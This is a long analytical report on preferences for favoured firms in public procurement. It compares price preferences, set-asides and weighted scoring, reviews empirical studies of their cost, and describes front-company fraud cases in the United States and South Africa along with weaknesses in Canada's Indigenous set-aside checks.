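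The result depends on what the law is trying to achieve. Pai and Vohra also consider a buyer or seller who wants firms in the favoured group to invest and become more competitive, a goal closer to the reasons governments usually give. A firm invests more if it could still win despite turning out to be fairly weak. Under this goal, the best subsidy varies with each firm's strength in a pattern too complicated for most statutes, and a set-aside may do better than any single flat or percentage subsidy.

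The ideal reward also depends on the target's unit. If the target is a number of contracts, the reward should be the same sum for each one. If it is an amount of money, as in the American goal, the reward should grow with the size of the contract, as a percentage preference does. A money target can also fall between two results that a preference can achieve. Suppose 20 million must go to qualifying firms and only two contracts are available, one of 10 million with a premium of 0.3 million and one of 20 million with a premium of 0.7 million. The cheapest way to meet the target is to award only the larger contract to a qualifying firm. But a preference between 3% and 3.5% secures only the smaller contract, and a higher one secures both. No preference secures the larger contract alone, for the same reason that bid B is out of reach, and *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution*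 shows that yes-or-no decisions are prone to this problem. With many contracts, the gaps tend to be small compared with the year's spending.

A yearly target is also difficult for an evaluator that sees one tender at a time, because whether a qualifying firm should win the seventh contract depends on what happens with the other nine. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) studies systems that learn what people want by asking them to choose between two outcomes in individual cases. It shows that these choices can reveal nothing about some goals that concern the whole set of decisions, such as proportionality. An AI evaluator that learned from officials' choices in individual tenders could miss a yearly target for the same reason, although the paper did not study procurement. A price preference set at the right level avoids this problem because it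 lets the evaluator judge each tender separately, but someone who can see the whole year has to set that level.

### When nobody knows the premiums in advance

In practice the buyer has to announce a preference before any bids arrive. Suppose it chooses 4%. If every premium is 0.2 million higher than expected, only one qualifying firm wins and the buyer misses its target. If every premium is 0.2 million lower, three win. A fixed requirement of two awards delivers two in either case, but it costs 0.8 million when premiums are high, and when they are low the buyer passes up a third award that would have cost only 0.3 million.

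Çelebi and Flynn (2024), in *Adaptive Priority Mechanisms*, analyse this trade-off for school places, where an authority values both high scores and diversity but doesn't know how applicants from different groups will score. Bonus points admit more minority students in years when those students score well, which the paper calls positive selection. A quota protects the number admitted, which it calls the guarantee effect. In their main example, the advantage of points over a quota is

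(κ / 2) × (1 − κγβ) × Var(ω)

Here κ is the number of minority students, γ is how much the authority values admitting them, β is how quickly that value falls as more get in, and Var(ω) is the uncertainty about relative scores. Points are better if κγβ is below 1, and a quota is better if it is above 1. More uncertainty makes the choice more important but never changes which option is better. The paper relates this to the economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 comparison of whether a regulator should fix a price or a quantity.

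For public buyers, points or a price preference therefore suit a goal where each further award is worth about as much as the last. A minimum suits a goal where falling short does much more harm than exceeding it does good. Çelebi and Flynn find that an intermediate rule does better than either. It gives a large bonus to the first minority students admitted and a smaller one as their number rises. Using data from Chicago's selective schools, they estimate that this rule would have eliminated 37.5% of the authority's loss from insufficient diversity, as measured by its estimated preferences. A public buyer could likewise lower its price preference as qualifying firms win contracts. But schools can consider all applicants together, whereas tenders arrive throughout the year, so firms that bid in January would get a larger preference than those that bid in November.

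### What each form offers a cheat

None of these models includes firms that lie about their social score. Once some do, the form of the rule affects which lies pay.

Under a constraint, a firm only has to reach the minimum, and points beyond it earn nothing. With a minimum of 10, a false claim of 10 points is therefore worth as much as a false claim of 20. Whether the false claim wins the contract then depends on the firm's price. If B had not bid, C would have been the only firm to pass, and the rule would not have limited its price. The buyer would have had to rely on its budget as a limit or cancel the tender.

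A weighted sum rewards each false point. Under the 80/20 split with a lowest bid of 10 million, each point offsets 125,000 in price. This limits the damage, since C stops winning once its price reaches 11.8 million, even with perfect papers. But it also gives firms that would never set up a front company a reason to exaggerate. If only A and B were bidding, A would lose by 84 to 85.6, and two exaggerated points would win it the contract. Under a minimum of 10, A would have to invent six. A reviewer is more likely to notice six invented points than two, which might pass as optimism about how many trainees the firm will hire.

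Lexical rules create either the weakest or the strongest temptation to make false claims. If the social goal only breaks ties on price, a false claim is almost never worth making. If the social goal comes first, the firm with the boldest claim wins whatever its price. Treating prices within a tolerance band as tied brings back some of the temptation, because a front whose price falls within the band can win on its claims alone. With a 10% band, C would have won by cutting its price to 11.0 million.

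A less obvious weakness of the yearly target is that it can favour front companies. The cheapest way to meet the target is to choose the qualifying firms with the smallest premiums, and a front's premium may be very small because an established ineligible firm does the work. Suppose the qualifying bidders on the first two contracts are both fronts. A 4% preference selects only those two, and the buyer reports that it met its target for 0.4 million. Using the next two contracts, where the qualifying bidders are genuine, would have cost 1.2 million. A buyer that looks only at cost per award would mistake the lower figure for a sign that its programme was working unusually well.

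### Minimums and trade-offs

The argument for letting goals compensate for each other is that strict limits can produce results nobody wants. With a minimum of 10 points, a bid of 9.0 million with 9 points would lose to bid B, and the public would pay 1.8 million more for three extra points. Tversky himself thought a rule with no compensation was "likely to be too restrictive in many contexts". The buyer may also get nothing if no bid reaches the minimum. A weighted sum ranks all the bids, and it rewards a firm for doing more than the law requires.

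With a weight, however, a low enough price can always make up for a firm contributing nothing to the social goal. Bid D, at 7.0 million with no social points, won easily under the South African formula. If the law was meant to ensure that some local people are trained on every large project, that result defeats its purpose, however much money it saves. With a minimum, officials also don't have to say how many apprenticeships a million is worth, a figure they would struggle to defend in court. A minimum is also easy to check afterwards, because the only question is whether the supplier met it.

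The choice therefore depends largely on what the legislature meant. If it wanted a certain share of the year's work to go to certain firms, a modest price preference and a running count will usually achieve this more cheaply than separate minimums. If it wanted every contract to meet the duty, the goal has to be a constraint. Strict priority for the social goal is hard to defend because it puts no limit on what the public might pay, but using the goal to break ties is reasonable.

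Buyers can also combine a minimum with points. Procurement Journey's *Award Criteria*, which is Scottish guidance, allows minimum standards within scored criteria if they are proportionate and clearly stated in the documents. The World Bank's *Rated Criteria* advises buyers not to score what a pass/fail test already covers, so the points would have to reward something beyond the minimum. Those points would bring back the incentive to exaggerate. If the buyer in the invented tender removed every bid below 10 points and then applied the 80/20 formula to the rest, the front company, C, would win again with 94.8 points to B's 92.

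## What do preferences cost, and do they help the intended firms?

The prices of bids A, B and C stayed the same under every rule. Real firms learn the rule before they bid, and an honest firm may respond by changing its price or not bidding. These responses can affect the cost of a preference more than the percentage set by law does.

### How honest firms respond

Under the 10% price preference, the buyer ranked A's 10.0 million bid as 11.0 million, and B won at 10.8 million. Suppose the work would cost A 9.3 million. A can then win by bidding 9.8 million, which counts as 10.78 million, and the preference saves the buyer 0.2 million. But if the work would cost A 9.9 million, A can't bid 9.8 million without losing money, so B wins and the buyer pays 0.8 million more than A's original price.

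A preference therefore raises the buyer's spending by moving some contracts to more expensive firms, and lowers it by pushing cheaper rivals to cut their margins on the others. The savings tend to be larger when the unfavoured firms have much lower costs, because they then have more margin to give up. The favoured firm may also change its bid. If B expects A to stay at 10.0 million, B can raise its price to just under 11.0 million and still win. Because bids are sealed, each firm has to guess what its rivals will bid.

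Preparing a bid also costs money, so a firm bids only if its expected profit covers that expense. A preference can keep firms like A away and attract firms like B. *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions* (Athey, Coey and Levin, 2013) uses a small example to show how this change in which firms bid can determine whether the government gains or loses. The government is selling timber, so it wants a high price, and it has set no minimum. One large firm values the timber at between 0 and 30, and two small firms each value it at between 0 and 10, with all values in each range equally likely. A firm must spend 0.75 to learn its value and take part.

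In an open sale, the two small firms stay away and the large firm gets the timber for nothing. If the government reserves the sale for small firms (a set-aside), both take part and the expected price is 3.3. If it instead lets the large firm bid but heavily favours the small firms' bids, all three take part and the expected price rises to 8.3. But if there had been two large firms, they would have bid the price up to 10 on average, and a set-aside would have reduced the government's revenue.

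### California's highway auctions

California gives small firms a 5% preference on road contracts paid for entirely by the state, but not on those with federal aid. *Are bid preferences benign?* (Marion, 2007) found that costs were 3.8% higher on contracts with the preference than on those without it. Marion attributed the difference to large, lower-cost firms bidding less often. Assuming the same firms bid either way, he estimated an efficiency loss of only 0.1% of procurement costs. When he accounted for large firms bidding less often, the loss rose to 3.6%, or 27 cents for each extra dollar that small firms won.

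Krasnokutskaya and Seim (2011), in *Bid Preference Programs and Participation in Highway Procurement Auctions*, studied 697 state-funded projects from 2002 to 2005. They inferred a firm's cost for a project by finding the cost at which its bid would have been the most profitable one to submit. They estimated the cost of preparing a bid from firms' decisions about whether to bid, and found that it averaged 2% to 4% of a project's expected price. With both sets of costs, they could simulate the auctions under other discounts.

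They estimated that the 5% preference raised small firms' probability of bidding by 3% to 21%, depending on the type of project, and lowered large firms' probability by 4% to 10%. The total number of bidders barely changed. The effect on price ranged from a 0.9% fall to a 2.4% rise. Small firms' expected profits rose by about 10% on average, and large firms' fell by about 8%.

California wanted small firms to receive 25% of the money. The simulations show what different discounts would achieve:

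| Discount for small firms | Small firms' share of work | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| none | 12.5% | – |
| 5% | 15.6% | +0.5% |
| 10% | 20.4% | +0.8% |
| 15% | 31.9% | +2.1% |
| 25% | 44.4% | +4.1% |

The paper says a discount of about 15% would roughly meet the target and raise costs by 1.4%. The table suggests a slightly smaller discount would be enough.

The two studies give different costs for the same programme. Marion compared real prices, but Krasnokutskaya and Seim point out that federally aided projects had their own preference scheme, for subcontractors, and differed from state-funded projects in other ways. Some of his 3.8% may therefore have other causes. The accuracy of their own figure depends on how well their model describes firms' decisions, and the figure leaves out long-run changes, such as new firms entering the industry. Both studies attribute much of the effect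 to changes in who bids.

### Set-asides compared with subsidies

A set-aside legally bars large firms from bidding, so its cost depends heavily on how many small firms take their place. Athey and colleagues examined 1,330 US Forest Service timber sales held in California between 1982 and 1989, including 163 set-asides. They estimated their model using only the unrestricted sales, and it predicted average prices in the set-asides to within 2%.

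They found that a set-aside reduced revenue by about 5% and the total gain to buyers and seller by 17%. The losses would have been 30% and 28% if no additional small firms had joined the bidding. Replacing the set-asides with a 6% subsidy for small bidders in every sale would have kept small bidders' volume the same and raised prices by 4%. Prices would have been slightly higher than with no preference, because the subsidy would have attracted more small bidders and made them compete more strongly with large firms.

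This result doesn't apply to every set-aside. The paper also simulated reserving the 197 sales where excluding large firms would do the least damage. Small firms would have won about the same volume, and revenue would have been about the same as with no preference. But officials would have needed the model's predictions to choose those sales, whereas a subsidy applies to every sale.

More recent studies of US federal purchasing find that set-asides can increase the number of bids. Cappelletti and Giuffrida (2024), in *Targeted Bidders in Government Tenders*, compared set-aside service and construction contracts from 2008 to 2018 with open contracts that had been about as likely to be set aside. Set-asides attracted about one more bid than open tenders, which averaged 3.6. After the award, however, small-business set-asides had 16.2% higher cost overruns, or about $55,000 per contract, and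 5.2% longer delays.

*The Impact of Preference Programs in Public Procurement* (Carril and Guo, 2025) found no such decline in performance at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2016 the Supreme Court ruled that the department had to apply its set-aside rule for firms owned by disabled veterans to orders it had exempted. These firms' share of one-off purchase orders rose from about 6% to over 25% within a year. Compared with a weighted combination of other agencies, the department received more bids after the ruling, though this estimate is imprecise, and its contracts performed no worse.

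What the agencies bought probably explains part of the difference. A new firm can start reselling medical supplies more easily than it can start building roads or running a complex service. Carril and Guo conclude that the veterans' programme imposed no significant costs on the government, but they had no data on unit prices. If the department paid 8% more for each box of gloves and every box arrived on time, the study's performance measures would not show the extra cost.

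### When a preference saves money

In *Affirmative action as a cost cutting tool in procurement markets*, Mummalaneni (2026) argues that a preference can reduce spending. He studied 2,331 small auctions in Virginia for goods such as canned vegetables and printer supplies. In the first year, the favoured group included small firms and those owned by women or minorities. These firms had much higher costs than their competitors, which allowed the competitors to charge high margins. He estimated that a fixed discount of 18% would have forced these margins down and cut spending by 1.56%. The next year, only small firms qualified, the estimated cost gap between the groups nearly vanished, and the best fixed discount would have saved only 0.016%.

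Similar reasoning helps explain why subsidies look better in the timber study than in California's road auctions. Athey and colleagues note that large highway contractors did not seem to have much of a cost advantage, which leaves a preference less room to reduce their profit margins.

The Virginia estimates assume that the discount doesn't change who bids. This is more plausible for canned vegetables than for roads, because a supplier can quote a price for vegetables with little preparation. But the average number of bids from small firms rose from 1.3 to 1.9 per auction after the rules changed to favour only them. Other changes may explain the rise, but it is still a reason to be cautious about savings as small as 1.56%.

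Mummalaneni also reports a much larger saving, 8.7%, if buyers choose the discount after seeing the bids. In his simulation, buyers apply it where it costs them least and use no discount in almost half the auctions. Firms keep bidding as if they expected the usual discount. Firms that bid every month would probably notice the change, and a secret discount conflicts with UNCITRAL's disclosure rules.

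### Do the favoured firms grow?

Preferences do give the intended firms more work, at least on paper. After the 2016 ruling, disabled veterans' firms that had already sold to the department became about 10 percentage points more likely to win an order in a given year. Among those that had won regularly, the total value of awards rose by 77%. Firms that had registered but never won gained only 2.2 points, although this more than doubled their very low chances. Disabled veterans' firms also rose from about 8% to 25% of the firms winning their first award from the department.

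The evidence that favoured firms learn to compete without help is weaker. Carril and Guo found no clear improvement in how long the new firms stayed in the federal market, and no increase in their success with other agencies. One explanation they suggest is that the programme attracted so many firms that they faced more competition from each other.

Cappelletti and Giuffrida studied an earlier surge in set-aside spending on disabled veterans' firms, in 2009. The firms most exposed to it began to sell a wider range of products and services, and there were weak signs that they sold more outside their home states. But they also came to depend more on set-asides. Cappelletti and Giuffrida suggest that some may have limited their growth to remain eligible, the behaviour UNCITRAL's guide warns about.

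Other research is more encouraging, with several studies of public contracts in general finding lasting growth among the winners. Winning a contract can help a firm invest or borrow, but it may help less if the firm must stay small to qualify for the next one. The two studies of veterans' firms rely mainly on federal records, so they could miss a firm that used its first government order to build a private business. They also count every certified firm as a beneficiary, even a front company.

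### Choosing a weight

Firms respond to the discount rule in force when they bid. A buyer who wants small firms to receive 25% of its spending will therefore get the wrong discount and the wrong cost if it takes last year's bids, recalculates the winners under several discounts, and chooses the lowest one that meets the target.

Krasnokutskaya and Seim show how large the error can be. When they let firms change their prices but held participation fixed, their model gave a discount of 45% and a cost increase of 1.43%. Once they let firms decide whether to bid, a discount of about 15% was enough. If California had used 45%, large firms would have stayed away and costs would have risen by 6.6%. Officials would not have noticed the mistake from the predicted cost, because it was almost the same as under the correct policy. Recalculating old bids is cruder still, because it holds prices fixed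 too.

Adding up the price differences between the winning and lowest bids can also overstate the cost of a preference. In Virginia, buyers passed over the lowest bidder in 19% of auctions. Without the preference, some of those low bidders might have asked for more, because they would have known they didn't have to beat a favoured rival.

Testing a formula on invented bids can still reveal faults in the arithmetic. But to predict the cost of a new weight, the buyer needs to know how firms will respond, which varies by market. Small firms already win many of the smaller road contracts in California without help, so Krasnokutskaya and Seim recommend different discounts for different types of project. A cautious buyer could apply a modest weight to some of its similar contracts, then compare who bids, what they charge and what the buyer finally pays with and without the weight.

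The buyer also needs records of firms that considered bidding and decided not to. California's transport department had lists of everyone who bought the detailed plans for a project, so the researchers could tell which of those firms had not bid. The department had advertised 869 state-funded projects in those years, but the researchers could use only 697 because it had not kept all the lists. Software that searches for the best weight in an archive of submitted bids will have no information about firms that didn't bid, however many tenders the archive contains.

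## How do front companies capture a preference?

A front company usually starts with an established firm that can do the work but doesn't qualify for the preference. It finds a firm that does qualify, or helps to set one up, and the two make a private agreement. The qualifying firm lends its name and certificate. The established firm chooses which contracts to pursue, prepares the bids and sets the prices. If the bid wins, the established firm does the work with its own staff. The buyer pays the qualifying firm, which keeps a fee and passes on the rest. In a pass-through, a qualifying firm wins a contract and hands most of the work to an ineligible one. The qualifying firm can be a real business with a genuine owner.

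### What the certificate is worth

In the invented tender, suppose the firm behind C can do the work for 9.5 million. If it bid in its own name under South Africa's 80/20 split, with the 2 social points it deserves, it would have to ask less than 9.6 million to beat A and B, and would make less than 0.1 million in profit. With C's certificate and 20 points, it can win at any price below 11.8 million. It asks 11.5 million and makes 2.0 million. If it pays C's owner 0.3 million to use the name, it still keeps 1.7 million.

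C's owner earns 0.3 million without hiring anyone or risking a loss on the job. An honest owner with the same certificate might earn more by doing the work, but would need staff, equipment and credit, which disadvantaged firms often lack. A preference meant to help firms acquire these things can make it easier to rent out the certificate instead. The officials running the tender also benefit, even if they suspect nothing, because they can report an award to a qualifying firm.

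With its true score of 70 points, C would have come last and B would have won. Instead, B loses a contract worth 10.8 million, even though it is an honest firm that the law was meant to help. It learns only that a rival scored better on the social goal.

### Schuylkill Products and Marikina

American states that receive federal transport money must set annual goals for the participation of disadvantaged firms in construction. At the time of this case, a firm qualified only if it was small and disadvantaged people owned at least 51% of it and ran it day to day. It also had to perform a "commercially useful function" on each contract, so merely passing money through its accounts was not enough.

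Schuylkill Products, a Pennsylvania company that made concrete beams for bridges, and CDS Engineers, a related construction company, did not qualify for the preference. In 1993 Schuylkill made an agreement with Marikina, a certified firm owned and managed by Romeo Cruz, an American of Filipino descent. Marikina would bid for subcontracts on road and transit projects, Schuylkill and CDS would do all the work, and Marikina would receive a fixed fee.

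The Third Circuit, a federal appeal court, described the details in *United States v. Nagle* (2015). Schuylkill found suitable jobs, prepared the paperwork and sent it to the main contractors in Marikina's name, using Marikina stationery and email addresses. It also used Marikina's login for the state's contract system. On site, CDS workers covered the logos on their vehicles with magnetic Marikina signs. Schuylkill had a stamp of Cruz's signature, which it used to pay the contractors' cheques into its own bank accounts. Marikina's payroll account paid the CDS workers, and CDS then reimbursed Marikina. Anyone who checked only the payroll would have concluded that Marikina employed these workers.

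Marikina's certificate was genuine, and Cruz did own the company. An inspector who checked only the share register would have found nothing wrong, because the deception was about who did the work.

By the time the scheme ended in 2008, Schuylkill and CDS had obtained and completed 336 contracts worth about $135 million through Marikina, according to the Third Circuit's *United States v. Nagle* (2016). Cruz and two executives pleaded guilty, as did Ernest Fink, who owned almost half of Schuylkill. In 2012 a jury convicted Joseph Nagle, who had inherited the majority stake and become president in 2004. Nagle received 84 months in prison. Fink first received 51 months, which the trial judge reduced to 41. The appeal court upheld both final sentences in November 2016.

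The courts had trouble measuring the harm. The trial judge first used the full value of the contracts, $135.8 million for Fink. The defendants replied that they had done all the work competently, so the government had lost nothing. In 2015 the appeal court told the judge to subtract the fair market value of the work. The judge then used the companies' net profits, about $1.04 million for Fink and $0.85 million for Nagle, whose figure covered only his four years in charge. The Third Circuit accepted this. It said the extra amount the government had paid, compared with normal competition, would also have been an accurate measure, but extremely hard to calculate for more than 300 contracts.

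Fink's figure is less than 1% of the value of the contracts. The companies had other reasons to want the work, which presumably helped keep their 140 or so employees busy. The figure also leaves out much of what the programme lost. The trial judge noted that genuine disadvantaged firms had missed out on both the profits and the chance to form useful connections in the industry. If Pennsylvania counted all the contracts towards its participation goals, its records overstated the work going to disadvantaged firms by about $135 million.

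In a later case described by the law firm Troutman, a painting subcontractor used a certified firm as a pass-through on two construction projects in Philadelphia. The Third Circuit upheld the fraud convictions. So did the US Supreme Court in 2025, ruling that prosecutors did not have to show that the defendants meant to cause an economic loss. Prosecutors still have to prove a scheme to deceive. This was easy in the Schuylkill case, with its magnetic signs and borrowed stationery, but it would be harder if the buyer's own officials knew about the front.

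### Swifambo and Vossloh

Officials at the Passenger Rail Agency of South Africa (PRASA) corruptly steered a contract to a front company. In 2011 PRASA asked Vossloh, a locomotive manufacturer in Spain, what trains the agency needed. PRASA then announced a tender, and its chief executive had an unqualified official write the specifications. They matched Vossloh's locomotives, according to GroundUp's *Appeal Court strikes down infamous locomotive contract*. In March 2012 PRASA's bid committee chose Swifambo, a recently formed black-owned company with no experience in rail. The 3.5 billion rand contract for 70 locomotives was signed a year later.

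Under Swifambo's separate agreement with Vossloh, Vossloh supplied the locomotives, and Swifambo accepted delivery and handed them to PRASA. A law-journal note on the case, *Interpretation of "Fronting Practice"* (2019), lists other terms that the High Court found revealing. Vossloh controlled every aspect of the contract, including appointments to Swifambo's steering committee. Swifambo did not know who Vossloh's suppliers were, and it had to destroy Vossloh's confidential information when the work ended. It therefore had little chance of learning how to supply locomotives itself.

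Vossloh could have gained credit for black empowerment lawfully. Werksmans' *Recent high court case clarifies fronting practices* explains that a multinational could earn ownership points without a black shareholder by contributing to an approved programme. Vossloh chose to use Swifambo instead.

The agency received only 13 of the 70 locomotives, and they were too tall for its network. By the time the contract was halted, it had paid about 2.65 billion rand, three-quarters of the price, according to GroundUp's *South Africa* (2026).

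A new PRASA board went to court, and in 2017 the High Court set the contract aside. Swifambo appealed. It did not dispute the evidence of corruption but insisted that it was an "innocent tenderer", according to the opening of the appeal judgment, reproduced by Polity. The Supreme Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in November 2018. Judge Carole Lewis wrote that Swifambo's real role was "to enable Vossloh to become the real bidder".

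#### What counts as fronting

South Africa's empowerment law defines fronting as any arrangement that directly or indirectly "undermines or frustrates" the law's objectives. It also lists specific practices, such as giving a black person a position without the economic benefits that normally come with it. The High Court held that Swifambo's agreement with Vossloh met the general definition and matched one of the listed practices. It said Swifambo was "merely a token participant" that had received money for the use of its empowerment rating.

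The court also held that fronting does not require anyone to misrepresent the arrangement to the state, and that an arrangement can be fronting even when officials are complicit. Before the law changed, prosecutors had to charge people who used fronts with common-law fraud, and so had to prove intention, misrepresentation and actual or potential harm. If misrepresentation were still required, the officials' corruption could have given the front a defence in this case, because officials who are part of a scheme know what they are buying and from whom.

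Swifambo also argued that it had not exploited any black person, because its owner had gained from the deal. The court replied that the victims were the people the law was meant to benefit, and that no particular individual had to suffer. A front's owner therefore can't make the arrangement lawful by agreeing to it and taking a share of the money.

This broad reading closes some obvious loopholes but leaves honest firms less certain about what they may do. Werksmans warned that the definition might cover genuine empowerment projects. *Interpretation of "Fronting Practice"* supported the outcome but criticised the court for treating Swifambo's ignorance of Vossloh's suppliers as a forbidden limitation on the identity of suppliers. According to the note, that phrase came from rules on selling businesses or assets to black-owned companies, where it had a different purpose. A new firm working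 with an experienced manufacturer would probably want to know how much of the job it must do itself, but the definition gives no percentage.

A tax case shows why subcontracting alone cannot be the test for a front company. Swifambo's liquidators tried to recover about 235 million rand in value added tax, arguing that it had been a shelf company with no genuine enterprise. In *Ndyamara N.O. and Others v CSARS* (2026), the High Court of South Africa rejected the claim, holding that Swifambo had supplied the locomotives for tax purposes, whether or not subcontractors had performed the work. Tax law was concerned with the sale, whereas empowerment law gave Swifambo an advantage because it was supposed to contribute more than its name.

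The preference was only one reason Swifambo won. The committee chose its bid even though the bid lacked a required empowerment plan and offered no locomotives designed or made in South Africa. Honest evaluators who applied the rules might well have rejected it, so the case shows what a front can do with help from inside the buyer. Marikina is better evidence of what one can achieve by deceiving the buyer.

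Parliament's public accounts committee heard in August 2026 that nobody had been prosecuted over Swifambo, and in October the commuter group #UniteBehind gave prosecutors 30 days to say what they had done. The statutory offence of fronting took effect in October 2014, more than a year after PRASA signed the contract, so it might not cover the original agreement. Prosecutors might have to rely on fraud or corruption charges for earlier conduct.

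### Five proxies and how to game them

Swifambo and Marikina both had qualifying owners and passed the work to someone else. Other schemes target different proxies, and several don't need a front company.

| Proxy | How someone can game it | What remains true on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A member of the favoured group holds the shares but has signed away the votes or profits | The share register |
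| Share of work | The qualifying firm signs the contract and an ineligible firm does the job | The name on the contract |
| Firm size | A firm turns down work to stay below a limit | Its revenue figures |
| Contract size | A buyer splits a purchase, or a bidder picks a price, so that a different rule applies | The value of each contract |
| Promises in the bid | A firm offers trainee places that it doesn't expect to provide | The wording of the offer |

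**Ownership.** GroundUp's *How can I report B-BBEE fronting?* describes companies that list black employees as shareholders or executives without their knowledge. Others agree to become shareholders but sign contracts that leave the votes and economic rights with the existing owners. The Department of Trade, Industry and Competition's *Trade, Industry and Competition on cases of fronting* mentions structures that involve thousands of people, and trusts whose supposed participants do not exist. Some firms bought false certificates from dishonest verification agencies. An evaluator who could see the underlying agreements would detect some of these schemes, but tenders usually require only the certificate.

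A law can require the winner of a contract to do a minimum share of the work. According to Werksmans, the South African regulations in force in 2017 generally stopped a winner from subcontracting more than 25% of a contract's value to a firm with a lower empowerment rating. Swifambo had passed on the full value of its contract. Share of value is still a proxy for share of work, because firms can change what appears in their accounts. If a certified firm buys steel for 6 million and resells it to its partner for the same price, its books show 6 million of activity that required almost no work. Marikina's payroll had a similar effect.

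**Firm size.** The same regulations made an exception for subcontractors with annual revenue below 10 million rand. A firm earning 9.8 million may have a reason to refuse an order worth 0.3 million, or to delay the invoice until the next financial year. Its owners could also start a second company and divide the work between the two. To find such behaviour, economists look for bunching, which means unusually many firms just below a limit and unusually few just above it. Bunching can show that the limit affects what firms do or report, but any one firm just below it may be there by chance. Bunching also doesn't distinguish a firm that stopped growing, and so gave up work that would have helped it develop, from one that hid some of its income.

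Buyers can also exploit thresholds by splitting contracts. Under the new British policy, social value must make up at least 20% of the score for a £6 million contract, but only 10% for each of two £3 million contracts. An official might split the purchase to avoid the higher weight, or for a good reason, such as making each part manageable for a small firm. The official's motive can't be determined from the contract values.

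Bidders can collude to exploit the South African threshold. When the invented prices were five times as high, A won with a bid of 50.1 million rand, which brought in the 90/10 split. If an ally of C also submits an acceptable bid of 49 million with no social points, the 80/20 split applies and C wins at 57.5 million. The ally doesn't have to guess the other prices precisely, because any bid above 46 million and up to 50 million would work. This would be illegal bid rigging, but the ally's bid would look like any other losing bid to an evaluator scoring the documents.

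A firm can earn social points for a promise in its bid, without having a certificate. Suppose the invented tender awards its social points for trainee places, and A copies B's offer with no intention of keeping it. A then scores 80 + 12 = 92 and wins easily at 10.0 million. It gets the same social score as B but keeps its price advantage, because only B's price includes the cost of training people.

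Broken promises are also hard to distinguish from honest failures. If A hires no trainees, it can say that nobody suitable applied, or that the project changed. An ownership document is already true or false when the firm submits it, but the buyer can't test a promise until the work is under way, when replacing the supplier would be expensive. To prove gaming, the buyer would need evidence of what the firm intended when it bid. It could prove a breach of contract without that evidence if the contract stated the promise in a form that someone could check.

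### What South Africa's complaints show

South Africa's B-BBEE Commission investigates breaches of the law on broad-based black economic empowerment. It began work in 2016 and had received 822 complaints by October 2020. According to the Department of Trade, Industry and Competition, 687 of these (83.5%) concerned fronting. Another 70 were about falsified certificates. The commission had finalised 386 cases and referred seven to the police and prosecutors.

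The B-BBEE Commission's *Annual Performance Plan 2024/25* (2024) puts the total at 1,298 complaints of all kinds by early 2024. *'Fronting Is Economic Sabotage'* (Magubane, 2026) reports that the commissioner, Tshediso Matona, told a meeting in February 2026 that 60 fronting cases referred for prosecution were "just sitting there".

These figures show that many people believe they have seen fronting, but not how many fronts exist. A complaint is an allegation, and only a court can convict someone of the offence. The commission has declined to investigate some complaints because they had no merit or fell outside its powers; SAnews' *Companies still fronting through trusts* reports 63 such complaints at one point. The complaints also cover more than public contracts, since companies use empowerment ratings to obtain mining licences and government grants. Finally, a count gives a dispute over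 a small cleaning contract the same weight as one over trains worth billions of rands.

The count also misses fronts that nobody reports. An employee who discovers that a company has listed her as a director without asking has a strong reason to complain, unlike a willing owner who receives a regular fee. The commission has named willing black participants as one of the trends it sees. Marikina's arrangement with Schuylkill suited both sides for about fifteen years. Complaints therefore probably over-represent arrangements in which someone felt cheated or the partners fell out.

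Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The commission received roughly 180 complaints a year up to October 2020 and about 140 a year over the next three years or so. Fronting may have become less common or harder to spot, or people may have stopped complaining because so few cases reached a court. To estimate how common fronting is, investigators would have to inspect a random sample of certified winners, including those nobody had complained about.

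## Why do the checks miss them?

Officials could catch a front company without waiting for a complaint by checking who owns a firm before it wins a contract and who does the work afterwards. Canada's federal rules call for both checks.

### Canada's 51%, 33% and 5% rules

Canada has reserved some federal contracts for Indigenous businesses (those of First Nations, Inuit and Métis people) since 1996. A firm qualifies for these set-asides if Indigenous people own and control at least 51% of it. On each set-aside contract, Indigenous businesses must do at least 33% of the work, measured by value. Every federal department must also award at least 5% of the value of its contracts each year to Indigenous businesses, whether through set-asides or not.

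The 33% rule is the one that should stop a pass-through, because a firm with a genuine Indigenous owner meets the 51% rule even if another company does the whole job.

Indigenous Services Canada, the department in charge, keeps a public directory of firms it has confirmed meet the 51% rule. Under its guidance since April 2022, a supplier must be in the directory or belong to an exempt group to win a set-aside. If the contract is worth C$2 million or more, the department must also audit the winner before the award.

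### What the Ombud found in 27 files

The Office of the Procurement Ombud, an independent federal watchdog, examined set-aside contracts from April 2023 to March 2025 in its *Procurement Practice Review of Contracts Awarded to Indigenous Businesses* (2026). Staff picked ten files from each of three departments, then dropped three that the prison service had mistakenly reported as set-asides. The remaining sample of 27 is too small to give a reliable rate for the whole government, but the results were poor for every check.

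| Check | When it happens | What it tests | What the files showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the supplier in the directory | Before the award | 51% rule | No evidence of it in 20 of 27 |
| Audit of large contracts | Before the award | 51% rule | No evidence of one in any of 13 |
| Monitoring by the department | During the work | 33% rule | No evidence of it in any of 23 |
| Audit on request | After the award | Both rules | No evidence of one in any of 23 |

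Officers may have looked up suppliers in the 20 files that show no directory check, since none of the three departments told them to keep proof. Most of those suppliers were listed, but three were not listed when they won their contracts and still weren't when the Ombud reported. In one case the employment department gave a contract without competition to a supplier it had advised to register, without confirming that it had done so. The department later argued that some Indigenous people may find registration exclusionary or burdensome. That may be true, and an unlisted firm can be Indigenous-owned, but nobody had established that this firm was.

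In 13 of the 24 tender processes, officials left out the clauses in which bidders certify that they are Indigenous businesses. Fifteen of the 16 contracts from those processes also had no clause requiring the supplier to stay eligible. If one of these suppliers turned out to be a front, the department would have had little in the contract to enforce.

Thirteen contracts were large enough to need an audit before the award. In nine cases, the Ombud found no sign that anyone had asked for one. In three more, all from a single tender, an officer wrote to Indigenous Services Canada, sent two reminders over two months, got no reply and awarded the contracts anyway. In the last case, the department answered that the contract could go ahead because the bidder was on the directory, although an audit is supposed to test whether such a listing is still correct.

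### Nobody checked the work

Even perfect ownership checks would have missed a front like Marikina, whose owner was genuine.

None of the 27 contracts had a clause on the 33% rule, because the government had never written a standard one. Suppliers had started work under 23 of the contracts, and none of those files showed that anyone had verified the Indigenous share.

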